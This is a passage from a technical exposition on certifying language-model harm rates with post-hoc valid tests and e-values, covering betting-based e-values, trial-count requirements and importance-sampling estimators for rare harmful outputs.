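Koning calls a test post-hoc valid if its average size distortion is at most 1 for every possible way of choosing the level from the data. For a harm-rate certificate, this has to hold at every harm rate at or above the limit. Koning proves that a test is post-hoc valid exactly when the average of 1/p is at most 1, so we can check this one average instead of every possible rule for choosing the level.

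The proof gives each run a score of 1/A if the evaluator certifies at a level A, and 0 otherwise.

1. The average score over all runs is the average size distortion. This is the quicker calculation from above.
2. The evaluator can certify at level A only if p ≤ A, and then 1/A ≤ 1/p. The score in any run is therefore at most 1/p, and the average distortion is at most the average of 1/p.
3. An evaluator who always declares A = p scores exactly 1/p in every run, so for this evaluator the average distortion equals the average of 1/p.

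The worst rule for choosing the level is to set it equal to the p-value, p, so a test that is valid under this rule is valid under any other. The exact binomial test is not valid under this rule because its average value of 1/p is 3.03, and validity requires an average of at most 1.

Koning calls p a post-hoc p-value if the average of 1/p is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A post-hoc p-value is also valid in the ordinary sense, but it is generally larger than the ordinary p-value from the same data. It must sometimes exceed 1 unless it always equals 1, which would make it useless. If p never exceeded 1, then 1/p would never fall below 1, so its average could be at most 1 only if p always equalled 1. An evaluator who gets a post-hoc p-value of 1.5 cannot issue a certificate.

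### E-values

The reciprocal of a post-hoc p-value is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true, meaning here that the harm rate is at or above the limit. According to Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), the name is only about five years old, although statisticians had used such quantities for most of a century. People often picture an e-value as the payout on a one-dollar bet that the model is safe enough. The odds give the bettor no advantage if the model is not safe enough, so a payout of $20 is some evidence that it is.

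To certify at level α, the evaluator needs an e-value of at least 1/α, which is 5 for the 20% level, 20 for the 5% level and 100 for the 1% level. For a level fixed in advance, the justification is Markov's inequality:

P(e ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (average of e) ≤ α

If a non-negative quantity reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those runs alone would push its average above 1. Koning's theorem also covers an evaluator who picks the level after seeing the e-value.

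A simple e-value for the 300-trial plan is 20 after a clean run and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.98 for a model at the limit and lower for worse models. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, points out that anyone can rewrite a fixed-level test in this way, so an evaluator who will use only one level loses nothing by reporting an e-value. But this e-value is little use at other levels. It is 0 after even one harmful output, however high an error level the customer would accept, and it never exceeds 20, which is too low for any level stricter than 5%.

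The evaluator has to choose the e-value before seeing the data. Suppose an evaluator has two e-values, the one just described and another that equals 5 after at most one harmful output and 0 otherwise. Each has an average below 1. If the evaluator reports whichever is larger, the result is 20 after a clean run and 5 after one harmful output, and its average is 1.72. This causes the same distortion as the original switch from 5% to 20%.

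### When the stakes move with the data

Grünwald arrives at e-values differently, by asking what people do with a test result. For example, a vaccine trial might start with a plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine turns out to work. If the evidence then looks much stronger than expected and the virus is spreading faster, officials may consider vaccinating everyone over 40. That would be a worse mistake if the vaccine does not work, and nobody had considered this option when setting the error level.

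In Grünwald's framework, each action has a loss, which measures how bad the action is if the null hypothesis is true. The decision maker caps the average loss in that case. With only two actions and one fixed loss, this is ordinary testing. For example, if a wrong rejection has a loss 20 times the cap, it may happen at most 5% of the time.

With more actions, the obvious rule for p-values is to take the strongest action for which p times the loss is at most the cap. Suppose four actions, from mildest to strongest, have losses of 0, 20, 100 and 500 times the cap. The decision maker then takes the second action when p is between 0.01 and 0.05, the third when p is between 0.002 and 0.01, and the fourth when p is below 0.002. The average loss is 0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500, or 2.6 times the cap. This average can grow without limit as the number of actions increases.

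In the first example, the decision maker knew all the losses in advance. In a second, officials offer only one costly action, which is more drastic when the p-value is lower. Grünwald puts the average loss at three times the cap. But the rule as stated would withhold the middle action for p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, which lowers the average loss to twice the cap, still more than the decision maker was prepared to accept.

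The rule for e-values is to take the strongest action whose loss is at most e times the cap. The loss in every run is then at most e times the cap, and since e averages at most 1, the average loss is at most the cap. The argument does not depend on who drew up the options or why. This is a large practical advantage because usually nobody knows which options officials would have considered if the data had been different.

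A contract for harm-rate certificates could create the same kind of stakes. For example, an evaluator who issues a false certificate at level α might pay a penalty of $1,000/α, which is $5,000 at the 20% level, $20,000 at 5% and $100,000 at 1%. The expected penalty would then be $1,000 times the average size distortion. The table shows the expected penalty for 300 trials on a model with a harm rate of exactly 1%.

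| How the evaluator sets the level | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 5%, fixed in advance | $981 |
| 5% after a clean run, 20% after one harmful output | $1,724 |
| The ordinary p-value, whatever it is | about $3,030 |
| Any level that an e-value supports | at most $1,000 |

An insurer could charge $1,000 per evaluation to cover the last policy without knowing how the evaluator picks levels. The insurer could not do this for ordinary p-values, because the expected penalty would rise to about $6,900 with 1,000 trials and keep rising with more.

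The bound depends on the penalty being proportional to 1/α. If the penalty were instead a flat $20,000 for any false certificate, an evaluator who uses the e-value that equals 5 after at most one harmful output, and certifies at 20%, would have an expected penalty of nearly $4,000. So the guarantee suits situations in which a mistake at a stricter level does more harm. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a funder deciding how much to invest in a new drug. The company's analysts recommend a larger investment when the trial results look better, and the funder loses the whole amount if the drug doesn't work. An AI developer is in a similar position if it releases a model more widely with a 1% certificate than with a 5% one. If it would release the model equally widely either way, a false certificate does the same harm at both levels, and the average ratio is a poor guide to that harm.

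### The large-sample version

When evaluators have many trials, they often replace exact calculations with approximations that improve as the number of trials grows. In *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) extend post-hoc validity to these approximations by requiring an average distortion of at most 1 in the limit. They prove that the resulting post-hoc p-values are exactly the reciprocals of asymptotic e-values, whose average has to be at most 1 only in the limit. The analyst gets a confidence interval at level α by keeping every parameter value whose e-value is below 1/α.

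In a test of the intervals, a simulated analyst searched for the lowest error level at which a true hypothesis is rejected. The standard interval's average distortion was well above 1, while the new intervals' average stayed below 1 as long as the analyst used levels of at most 100%.

The analyst must still fix a tuning constant before seeing the data, and its best value depends on the error level chosen later. Chugg and colleagues suggest guessing that level. If both the guess and the level finally chosen lie between 0.1% and 20%, a wrong guess widens the interval by at most about 18% in large samples.

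These methods are risky for rare harms. The width of the tightest interval in the paper is proportional to the sample standard deviation, which is zero when a run produces no harmful outputs. The interval then shrinks to zero alone and appears to support any harm limit, however low. An evaluator who expects few or no harmful outputs needs an exact e-value.

### What an average leaves open

A guarantee about the average distortion barely constrains the distortion at any particular level. A stricter guarantee would keep the distortion at most 1 at each level the evaluator chooses, but Koning shows that only a test that never certifies can provide it. For example, if an evaluator always certifies at level p, every run with p = 5% ends in certification. For an unsafe model, the actual error among those runs is 100%, so the distortion is 20. In general the distortion is 1/p, which exceeds 1 whenever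 p is below 100%.

The stricter guarantee also rules out harmless behaviour. Another of Koning's analysts rejects only when p ≤ 0.01 but declares a level of 2%. This analyst makes the same rejections as a fixed 1% test and claims less for them. But every run with a declared level of 2% is a rejection, so the distortion at that level is 50. The average distortion is 0.5, which reflects the analyst's caution much better.

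The average guarantee allows more false certificates than a reader might expect. For example, an evaluator could issue false certificates at the 5% level in 2.5% of runs and at the 20% level in another 10%. The average distortion is 0.025/0.05 + 0.10/0.20 = 1, so this is allowed, even though 12.5% of runs end in a false certificate. Chugg and colleagues similarly warn in the large-sample paper that people who compute many confidence intervals at levels chosen after the results should not expect any particular percentage of them to contain the truth. They should expect only that the average score will be at most 1 if each miss scores 1/α and each success scores 0.

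An evaluator can get an ordinary error probability back by committing never to certify at an error level above 20%. Every certificate then requires an e-value of at least 5, so by Markov's inequality the probability of a false certificate, counting all levels together, is at most 20%. This works only if the evaluator sets the ceiling before seeing the results.

### When ordinary p-values are enough

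Suppose a regulator announces in advance that it will accept only certificates at a level of 5% or lower, and an evaluator submits certificates at level p, using ordinary p-values. The average distortion is 3.03 with 300 trials, and infinite for a continuous p-value. But the regulator accepts a certificate only if p ≤ 0.05, which happens in at most 5% of runs on a model whose harm rate is at or above the limit. The regulator therefore has the protection of a fixed 5% test, because it set its cutoff before the results, even though the evaluator chose the level afterwards.

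The same is true of the evaluator who switches to 20% after one harmful output. The regulator ignores the certificates at 20% and accepts only those from clean runs, which an unsafe model gets at most 4.9% of the time. This regulator doesn't need e-values, and using them makes a test less likely to detect a real difference. Koning compares an ordinary test with an e-value test on a single measurement from a bell curve, to decide whether its mean is 0 or 1. The ordinary 5% test rejects a mean of 0 when the data are at least about 3.14 times as likely under a mean of 1. The e-value test requires them to be at least 20 times as likely. If the mean really is 1, the ordinary test detects it 26% of the time and the e-value test only 0.6% of the time.

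E-values become useful when a regulator may choose the error level after seeing the results. It might accept a certificate with a 20% error level for a model that hospitals are waiting for, or ask for 1% because early results looked so good that a wider release is being discussed. A guarantee based on a fixed cutoff no longer holds, because nobody knows what cutoff the regulator would have applied to different results. The same problem arises when a certificate is published for many customers with different stakes. In Grünwald's example, a company finds a 15-year-old drug trial that met its planned 5% level with a p-value below 0.01. The drug is now much cheaper to produce, and the company would go ahead if the planned level had been 1%. If the trial had reported an e-value above 100, the company could act on it and keep its average loss within the cap, but the p-value doesn't give that assurance.

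### The dispute over the average ratio

Replacing an error probability with an average ratio changes what a test guarantees, and the statisticians who proposed it know that readers may object. Chugg and colleagues give four arguments for the change in their paper on admissibility. First, decision theory has used average losses since the 1930s, for good mathematical reasons. Second, they say that people who want to keep error levels and power but choose the level late have no other option. Third, practitioners already misunderstand p-values, so a new measure might avoid some of the confusion. Fourth, an average over many uses reminds readers that any single study may be wrong.

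The first argument is the strongest, at least for people who can quantify how bad their mistakes would be. The third is a guess about how practitioners would react, with no evidence that they understand average ratios any better. The fourth applies equally to ordinary error probabilities, which also describe long runs of studies. The large-sample paper, written by a partly different group, is more reserved. It declines to advocate for either kind of guarantee and suggests that researchers report post-hoc p-values and intervals alongside the standard ones.

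Bayesian statistics offers another way to handle stakes that are set after the results. A Bayesian evaluator assigns a probability to each possible harm rate before testing, which is called the prior. The evaluator then updates the prior on the data and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Chugg and colleagues prove that this remains optimal on average over the prior even if someone chooses the losses after seeing the data. But any error guarantee then depends on the prior, and two parties who disagree about a model's safety are unlikely to agree on a prior.

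Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, concedes that the existing arguments for the average ratio were heuristic and perhaps owed most to its convenient link with e-values. The paper replaces them with three axioms:

1. Whether a procedure is valid depends only on how often it leads to each decision.
2. For a level fixed in advance, validity means what it has always meant.
3. If someone picks among tests without looking at the data, the result is valid if all the tests are valid, and invalid if all of them are invalid.

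Koning proves that an average distortion of at most 1 is the only criterion that satisfies all three axioms. The evaluator who switches from 5% to 20% illustrates the argument. Suppose a second evaluator tosses a weighted coin before testing. With probability 57%, this evaluator runs a test with a declared level of 5% and an actual error of 8.6%, and otherwise runs one with a declared level of 20% and an actual error of 34.5%. Both tests exceed their declared levels, so the procedure is invalid by the second and third axioms. But it produces false certificates at 5% in 4.9% of runs and at 20% in 14.9% of runs, the same rates as the first evaluator's procedure. By the first axiom, the first evaluator's procedure is therefore invalid too.

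Ordinary p-values satisfy the first two axioms but only part of the third. Koning gives an example of two invalid p-values. One has a 2% chance of being 0.01 or less, where the limit is 1%, and the other has an 8% chance of being 0.05 or less, where the limit is 5%. An analyst who tosses a fair coin to choose which one to report gets a valid p-value. Koning shows that every procedure that meets the p-value standard but not the e-value standard is equivalent to a random choice among invalid tests.

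This usefully reduces the disagreement to one property, but it does not compel anyone to adopt e-values. The regulator with a fixed 5% cutoff cares only about how often it receives false certificates with a declared level of 5% or less. If tossing a coin to choose between two bad tests keeps that rate below 5%, the regulator has no obvious reason to object. The third axiom is more persuasive for readers who will see the declared level and act on it.

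Koning also reads some recent work as a sign of doubt about the ratio. Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan, and separately Meiyi Zhu and Osvaldo Simeone, instead require the probability of a false rejection to be no higher than the average declared level. This criterion is easier to explain than an average ratio, and its existence weakens the claim that there is no other option. Its drawback is that the average includes levels declared in runs that end without a rejection. Suppose an evaluator falsely certifies at the 10% level in 20% of runs. If the evaluator also declares 10% in the runs without a certificate, the average level is 10% and the procedure is invalid. Declaring 30% in those runs instead raises the average to 26% and makes the procedure valid, although the certificates are the same.

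In the extreme case, an evaluator who declares a level close to 100% after every failure may falsely certify at 5% in up to 51.3% of runs. That seems disqualifying for safety certificates, since nobody looks at the level of a certificate that was never issued. It may matter less in conformal prediction, the field Gauthier and co-authors work in, where every run shows users a set of plausible answers and its level. Gauthier and Jordan also co-wrote the large-sample paper, which uses the ratio.

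Koobs and Koning's proposal for harm limits avoids this dispute when the error level is fixed, because an ordinary confidence bound is enough. An evaluator who wants to choose both the limit and the level after seeing the results has to accept some form of average guarantee.

### No best e-value for every level

An evaluator who accepts the average ratio needs only e-values. Koning shows that for any post-hoc valid test, there is an e-value that certifies whenever that test does, at the same level or a stricter one. Grünwald proves a similar result for decisions whose losses are chosen after the results. A decision rule is admissible if no other safe rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Under mild conditions, the admissible rules are the ones that use an e-value as described above.

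Chugg and colleagues think Grünwald's definition rules out too few tests, because it counts one test as better than another only if it is at least as good for practically every possible dataset. They compare average losses instead, and with a single fixed level their definition gives the classical most powerful test. Their main results cover one specific null hypothesis against one specific alternative, such as a harm rate of 1% against 0.1%, which is a simpler problem than certifying a harm rate.

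Even so, admissibility does little to narrow the choice. If the level may be any function of the data, then under mild assumptions every test with a worst-case average distortion of exactly 1 is admissible. An evaluator can therefore rule out only e-values whose average is needlessly below 1.

Chugg and colleagues also show that no test is best for every error level chosen after the results. In the 300-trial example, an e-value of 20 after a clean run contributes 0.98 to the average e-value, which may not exceed 1. An e-value of 5 after one harmful output would add another 0.74. The total would exceed the limit, so the evaluator cannot use both and has to set the e-value for each result before the first trial.

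## Building an e-value from counts of harmful outputs, and what it costs in trials

The evaluator can set those values in advance by treating each trial as a bet. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets on each trial that the model's harm rate is below the limit, and the final wealth is the e-value.

### The bet on each trial

Before testing, the evaluator picks a rate q below the harm limit p0. A clean trial multiplies the wealth by (1 − q)/(1 − p0), which is slightly more than 1. A harmful output multiplies it by q/p0, which is less than 1. After n trials with k harmful outputs, the e-value is

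e = [(1 − q)/(1 − p0)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (q/p0)ᵏ

This number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results at a harm rate of q divided by their probability at a harm rate of p0. Ramdas and Wang give the same formula for a bet that a rate is higher than some value, and it works equally well for a bet that the rate is lower.

To be a valid e-value, the wealth must average at most 1 at every harm rate at or above the limit. The proof has three steps:

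1. If θ = p0, one trial multiplies the wealth by p0 × q/p0 + (1 − p0) × (1 − q)/(1 − p0) on average. This is q + (1 − q), or exactly 1.
2. If θ is above p0, harmful outputs are more common. They pay less than clean trials, so the average falls below 1.
3. The trials are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is at most 1.

The proof works for any q below p0. A poor choice of q makes the evaluator less likely to certify a good model, but it never raises the risk of certifying a bad one.

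### Two bets at a 1% limit

The boldest choice is q = 0, a bet that the model never produces harm. With a 1% limit, each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so 300 clean trials turn $1 into $20.39. The reciprocal of this e-value is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, which is also the exact p-value. So when every trial is clean, the e-value needs no more trials than the ordinary test, and both reach the 5% level after 299.

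With this bet, a single harmful output reduces the wealth to zero, and later clean trials cannot restore it. The bet therefore suits only an evaluator who is confident that no trial will produce a harmful output.

A more cautious evaluator might pick q = 0.5%, half the limit. A clean trial then multiplies the wealth by only 1.005, so reaching an e-value of 20 takes 595 clean trials. But a harmful output only halves the wealth, and about 138 more clean trials make up the loss.

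Suppose this evaluator runs 1,000 trials and gets two harmful outputs. The e-value is about 38, which supports a certificate at the 2.6% error level. The exact p-value from the same data is 0.27%, about a tenth of that, but only the e-value lets the evaluator choose the error level after seeing the results.

### Choosing q

Because each trial multiplies the wealth, its logarithm grows by addition, and the average growth per trial shows how well a bet will do in the long run. For a model with harm rate θ, this average is

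θ ln(q/p0) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p0)]

Average log wealth is highest when q = θ, so the best bet sets q to the evaluator's own estimate of the harm rate. The table shows roughly how many trials average log wealth takes to reach ln 20, again with a 1% limit.

| True harm rate | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 445 trials | 690 trials |
| 0.5% | Never | 1,940 trials |

An overly optimistic bet is worse than an overly cautious one. An evaluator who bets on 0.1% tends to lose money whenever the true rate is above about 0.39%, even though any rate below 1% deserves a certificate, and the expected loss grows with more testing. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, likewise warn drug researchers that a bet tuned to an effect much larger or smaller than the real one may have very little power. They recommend simulating a bet's power before using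 it.

An evaluator with no good guess for q can divide the initial dollar among several values. The total is still an e-value, because an average of e-values is an e-value. The table compares some ways to divide the dollar.

| Method, for a 1% limit | Clean trials needed for the 5% level | Trials needed if one is harmful | Strictest level supported by 2 harmful outputs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
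| Exact test, level set beforehand | 299 | 473 | 0.27% |
| q = 0 | 299 | No number is enough | None |
| q = 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 2.6% |
| Half the dollar on each of these two bets | 352 | 871 | 5.2% |
| The dollar spread evenly over every q from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 | 2.2% |

The even spread does better than q = 0.5% in every column, so it seems a sensible default for someone who knows little about the model. An evaluator who splits the dollar in half between the two bets always ends up with at least half of what the better bet would have produced from the whole dollar.

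The evaluator may also change q during the run. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) allow each bet to depend on all earlier outcomes, as long as the bettor sets it before seeing the next outcome. Each trial still multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average, whatever the earlier outcomes were.

Dividing the dollar is itself a changing bet of this kind. If half is on q = 0 and half on q = 0.5%, the combined bet on the first trial is at 0.25%. After 300 clean trials, most of the money is in the q = 0 half, so the combined bet has fallen to 0.09%. The first harmful output wipes out the q = 0 half, and the evaluator bets at 0.5% from then on.

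### Why the bet has to come first

After two harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, a bet on q = 0.2%, the observed rate, would have given the largest e-value of any q, 123 instead of 38. An evaluator can report 123 only if they set q = 0.2% before testing.

We can see how much damage choosing q after the results does by returning to the 300 trials of a model exactly at the 1% limit and assuming the evaluator always reports the q that is best in hindsight.

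| Harmful outputs | How often this happens | Best q in hindsight | Reported value | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0 | 20.4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 0.33% | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.67% | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 3 or more | 57.8% | 1%, which means no bet | 1 | 0.58 |

The average is about 2.2, more than twice the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-value. With 1,000 trials it is about 3.4. Clean runs alone contribute 1 to the average, so anything the evaluator reports after other results raises it above the limit.

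An evaluator can still use this rule by announcing beforehand that they will divide the result by 2.22. The average e-value is then 1 for a model at the limit and lower for worse models, but 300 clean trials give an e-value of only 9.2. The evaluator therefore has to fix in advance the rule that turns results into an e-value, though that rule may refer to the results.

If q changes during the run, the final wealth depends on the order of the trials, so the evaluator has to fix the order in advance too. Otherwise they could shuffle the transcripts until the wealth came out high. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which applies betting to certifying language-model outputs, describes a cautious alternative that computes the final wealth for 22 pre-registered orders and keeps the lowest. This can only make a certificate harder to get.

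Ramdas and Wang use the same idea to explain why p-values look so much stronger than e-values. A contract that costs $1 and pays $1/r if the p-value is at most r is a fair bet for any r chosen beforehand. The reciprocal of the p-value is the payout from the best r in hindsight. With two harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, that payout is $373, but nobody could have known beforehand which contract to pick.

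### The price relative to p-values

The e-value test has less power than the exact test. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 trials and wants to certify a 1% limit at the 5% level. The exact test allows up to four harmful outputs. The e-value with q = 0.5% reaches the required 20 only if there are at most two. A model with a true harm rate of 0.2% passes the exact test 95% of the time and the e-value test 68% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, the figures are 44% and 12%.

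The e-value test is stricter than it needs to be if the evaluator only wants a certificate at the 5% level. A model exactly at the limit passes it only 0.27% of the time, although the evaluator was willing to accept 5%. The extra strictness allows the evaluator to make claims at other levels too. For example, 1,000 trials with no harmful outputs give an e-value of 154, which is enough for a certificate at the 0.65% level, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose that level in advance.

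E-values have a disadvantage of similar size in drug trials. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials with two groups of patients and 20 planned looks at the data. A conventional design calibrated for those 20 looks detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a betting e-value. When researchers monitored the data continuously, the e-value detected the effect more often, so the disadvantage depends on how freely they monitor the data.

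### Graded scores

Some graders give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. An evaluator can bet on the average score by multiplying the wealth after each trial by

1 + λ(p0 − x)

where x is the score and λ, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and 1/(1 − p0). Scores below p0 make money and scores above it lose money. If the true average score is at or above p0, the average of p0 − x is zero or negative, so the wealth cannot grow on average. The upper limit on λ ensures that even a score of 1 leaves the wealth at zero or above.

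For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the earlier bet in another form, with λ = (p0 − q)/[p0(1 − p0)]. At a 1% limit, q = 0.5% corresponds to λ ≈ 0.505. The new form has the advantage that a minor harm reduces the wealth less than a serious one does. A score of 0.25 lowers it by 12%, while a score of 1 halves it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every series of exactly fair bets on the average of such scores has this form, so using it doesn't exclude any of them.

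*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses this bet with λ capped at 0.5, so that no single bad output can end the run. When the limit is low, the cap increases the number of trials needed. At a limit of 1%, even the largest permitted bet needs 601 trials with a score of zero to reach an e-value of 20, about twice as many as the largest bet possible without the cap.

A certificate for graded scores also means something different. An average score of 0.01 could mean that one output in 100 is as harmful as possible, or that one in 25 scores 0.25. Readers who care about the worst outputs need to know which of these is the case.

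### One curve for every limit and level

So far the limit has been fixed at 1%. To choose the limit after seeing the results as well, the evaluator calculates an e-value for every possible limit from the same data. For each error level α, they then find the lowest limit whose e-value is at least 1/α. Koobs and Koning call the resulting list of limits an equivalence curve, and they prove that someone can look at the curve after the results are in and pick any point on it.

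The proof requires that the e-value never falls as the limit rises, which is true if q is always zero or always half the limit. Suppose the evaluator picks a limit L and a level α from the curve.

1. The certificate is false only if θ ≥ L.
2. The e-value at L is at least 1/α. The e-value at θ is at least as high, because θ is the higher limit.
3. So whenever a certificate is false, 1/α is no larger than the e-value at θ. That e-value averages at most 1, and therefore the average size distortion is at most 1.

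As with the confidence bound, the argument works because the evaluator does not need to know θ. Choosing both the limit and the level after seeing the results requires no more trials than choosing only the level at that point.

The table shows the limits that 300 trials support. For the e-value columns, the evaluator committed beforehand to setting q at half of each limit.

| Error level | Clean run, exact bound | Clean run, e-value | One harmful output, exact bound | One harmful output, e-value |
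|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54% | 1.06% | 0.99% | 1.52% |
| 5% | 0.99% | 1.97% | 1.57% | 2.42% |
| 1% | 1.52% | 3.00% | 2.19% | 3.45% |

After one harmful output, a customer could accept "below 1.52%" at the 20% level or "below 2.42%" at the 5% level, and may choose the level after seeing the whole e-value column. The exact bounds are lower, but each is valid only if the customer chose that level in advance.

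With q = 0 at every limit, the e-value and Clopper-Pearson bounds agree at every level α after a clean run (one with no harmful outputs). The e-value at a limit p0 is then (1 − p0)⁻ⁿ, which is at least 1/α when p0 is at least 1 − α^(1/n). That smallest p0 is also the Clopper-Pearson bound.

The Clopper-Pearson curve matches the q = 0 curve when no outputs are harmful, but only the q = 0 curve is safe to browse. An evaluator who commits to q = 0 gets no certificate at any limit or level after even one harmful output. The Clopper-Pearson bounds still support claims after one or two harmful outputs, and those additional claims push the average distortion above 1.

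Koobs and Koning also show how to combine curves. If two laboratories test the same model independently, they can multiply their e-values at each limit. With q at half the limit, 300 clean trials give an e-value of 4.5 at the 1% limit, and multiplying the e-values from two such runs gives 20.5. If both curves come from the same transcripts, multiplying would count the evidence twice, so the analysts can instead take an average with weights set in advance.

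### How many trials lower limits require

Kaur has in effect already calculated how many trials these bets need. Kaur compares a model with harm rate p to one with half that rate, and calculates how strongly a clean run favours the safer model. The likelihood ratio used, [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ, is exactly the reciprocal of the e-value for a limit of p and q = p/2. So where Kaur writes that a clean run shifts belief towards safety by a factor of 100, an evaluator who had committed to this bet could report an e-value of 100.

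The table gives the number of clean trials needed at each limit. The column for an e-value of 20 comes from the same formula, and the others are Kaur's figures.

| Harm limit | Exact 5% test, or q = 0 with e = 20 | Half the limit, e = 10 | Half the limit, e = 20 | Half the limit, e = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 595 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 5,987 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 59,911 | 92,097 |
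| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 599,142 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many trials. Betting on half the limit doubles the number of trials needed for the 5% level, whatever the limit. This doubling matters much less than the choice of limit, because going from 1% to 0.1% increases the number of trials more than any choice of bet in the table.

Kaur interprets the ratio as a change in the odds between two specific harm rates. Using it to estimate how likely the model is to be safe requires a prior. The same number can be used as an e-value without a prior, and it then covers every harm rate at or above the limit. The two interpretations suit different readers but require the same testing.

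Kaur's comparison of clean runs with single failures also shows that whether a run with one harmful output still favours safety depends on the limit. On a benchmark of 520 prompts with a 1% limit, a clean run gives an e-value of 13.7 and a run with one harmful output gives 6.8, which still favours safety. At a 0.1% limit, the values are 1.3 and 0.65. One harmful output halves the e-value in both cases, but at the lower limit the other 519 trials raise it too little to offset the halving.

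As an illustration, Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible. This rules out certifying a 0.001% limit, even with the boldest bet and no harmful outputs. For harms that rare, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

### Estimating rare harm rates

Rates this low matter for widely used models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, something that happens once in a million messages happens thousands of times a day.

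Several groups have therefore developed ways to estimate rare harm rates without waiting for harm to occur naturally. A common one is importance sampling. The researcher makes an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, samples responses from it, and weights each response by w, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the average of w × h is the original model's harm rate.

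In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also show why a few samples per prompt can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

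Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead and estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most verifiable tests, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for the training of the altered model.

Other methods work through intermediate stages. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, but at several points during generation they copy the partial responses that seem to be heading towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each the probability of moving from one stage to a somewhat more severe response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language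 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar technique from particle physics to the model's internal activations, because text is too discrete to change in small steps.

For events rarer than one in ten million, Yang and colleagues needed only 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, with an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is remarkably good for such rare events, but it is still an estimate rather than a certificate, and an error that large would leave a developer unsure whether the model's harm rate is above or below a limit.

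Most of these methods also estimate the harm rate for one fixed prompt, but a certificate usually covers a population of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's harm probability by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who wants a certificate would also have to draw the prompts at random from the stated source.

### Why importance weights need an upper bound

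The weighted outcome x = w × h has the harm rate as its average, so the evaluator can use it in the bet for graded scores if there is a known number B that no harmful response's weight can exceed. The evaluator then has to keep λ at or below 1/(B − p0). Without these limits, a harmful response with a large enough weight would make the wealth negative, which must never happen.

The bound B also determines how much the evaluator's wealth can grow. With the largest permitted bet, each trial without harm multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p0/B). Ordinary sampling has B = 1, and certifying a 0.001% limit takes 299,572 trials without harm. If the altered model makes every possible harmful response at least 100 times as likely, B = 0.01 and certification takes 2,995.

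It is hard to ensure that B bounds the weight of every harmful response. Suppose the altered model is much more likely than the original to explain how to make weapons, but less likely to encourage self-harm. The original model encourages self-harm in one response in 10,000, ten times the limit, and the altered model does so in one in a million. An evaluator who saw only small weights and assumed B = 0.01 would run 2,995 trials. If there were no other harm, the evaluator would see no harmful responses in 99.7% of such runs and would certify the original model. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and identify it as a central challenge in designing the altered model, because a missed kind of harm can have an extremely large weight.

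The largest weight in the sample therefore cannot replace a proven bound. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which most patients have a weight of 5 but a small high-risk group has a weight of 1,000. A researcher whose sample happened to include no one from that group would have no reason to suspect that such large weights exist.

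An evaluator can cap every weight at 2 by drawing each whole response from the original model with probability one half and from the altered model otherwise, then calculating the weights for this mixture. But a bound of 2 is worse than the 1 of ordinary sampling, so the 0.001% certificate would need about 600,000 trials. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token, the short piece of text a model produces in one step, so the bound multiplies with length. With equal mixing, it doubles with each token and passes one million after 20 tokens.

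The method of Liu and colleagues gives bounded estimates without any such device. Its weights always add up to 1, so each run gives an estimate between 0 and 1, and the estimate is correct on average however small the run. An evaluator can bet on these estimates directly. But because the bound is 1, a whole run, which may involve many responses, can raise the e-value no more than one ordinary clean trial can.

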